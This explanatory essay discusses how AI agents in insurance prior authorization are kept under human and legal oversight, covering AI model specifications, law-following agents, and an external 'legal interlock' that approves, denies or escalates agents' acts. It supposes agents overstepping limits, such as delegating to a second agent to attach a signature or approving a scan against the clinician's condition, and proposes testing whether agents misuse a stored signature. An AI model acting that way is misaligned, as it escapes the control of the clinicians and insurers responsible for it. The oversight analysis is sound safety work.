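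OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it said that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the new one puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws" when it describes the rules that nobody can override, and adds a note that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. That note would cover asking a second agent to attach the signature.

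Mowshowitz also regretted that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects down to a level that users can override. The 2025 list of side effects included sending emails, so a deployer that wants its agent to be careful about outgoing letters should now say so in its own instructions.

A model is not entitled to choose the outcome it prefers, even if its judgment is better. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. An agent that thinks six weeks of physiotherapy is too strict a condition for a scan can tell the clinician so, but it should not approve the scan for that reason.

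In a passage of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic wants its model Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, like a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude does not have to give its reasons for declining. An agent handing back a decision should give its reasons, because the clinician needs to know why the case has reached her. Anthropic also notes that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, so an insurer that buys such a model should ask which parts apply.

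These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as described. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them official power. An insurer could run a similar test on a copy of its system that cannot send mail. It could order the agent to use the stored signature on 100 refusals, with a different excuse each time, and count how many letters the agent tries to send.

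### A check outside the agent

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which a component separate from the agent, called a legal interlock, checks each act with legal consequences before the agent can carry it out. The rules it applies come from contracts and other legal instruments that an identified person has approved in advance.

The interlock allows an act, denies it, escalates it to the responsible person, or forwards it to the system that governs the matter under the relevant contract. It escalates when the rules do not settle the question or when a rule requires a human. An insurer could write a rule that escalates every refusal on medical grounds, and the agent could not suppress the escalation or work around it. If the responsible clinician approves an act, the interlock carries out exactly that act and records the decision under her name.

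Blycha and colleagues compare the person who approves the rules to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to trade. Approving rules in advance works for authorizing scans that meet fixed criteria, but not for refusing scans in California, because the clinician there has to consider the particular patient.

The rules would also cap the rate of escalations. If there were too many, the rules would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. For an insurer, either response could make the overload worse, because an agent that may approve fewer scans sends more of them to the same clinicians, and requiring a second approver adds to their work.

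A similar problem affects the machine-learning component that they expect to add. It would learn from people's past decisions. It could block an act or ask for further approval, but it could never permit an act that the rules deny. This design is cautious for payments, but if it blocks the approval of a scan, a patient has to wait.

The evidence for such outside checks is encouraging but indirect. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a simpler layer of rules around four leading models that gave public-sector advice. The rules improved every model's results across about 12,600 scored responses. But the test covered single answers, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino excluded agents from their recommendations.

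Blycha and colleagues regard law-following agents as complementary to the interlock, since such agents would attempt fewer acts that it has to deny. They also accept that their design cannot make the responsible person think carefully about what reaches her. An approval under a physician's name might come from someone who never opened the file, or from a manager who has her login. The insurer should therefore let only the physician control her approval credential.
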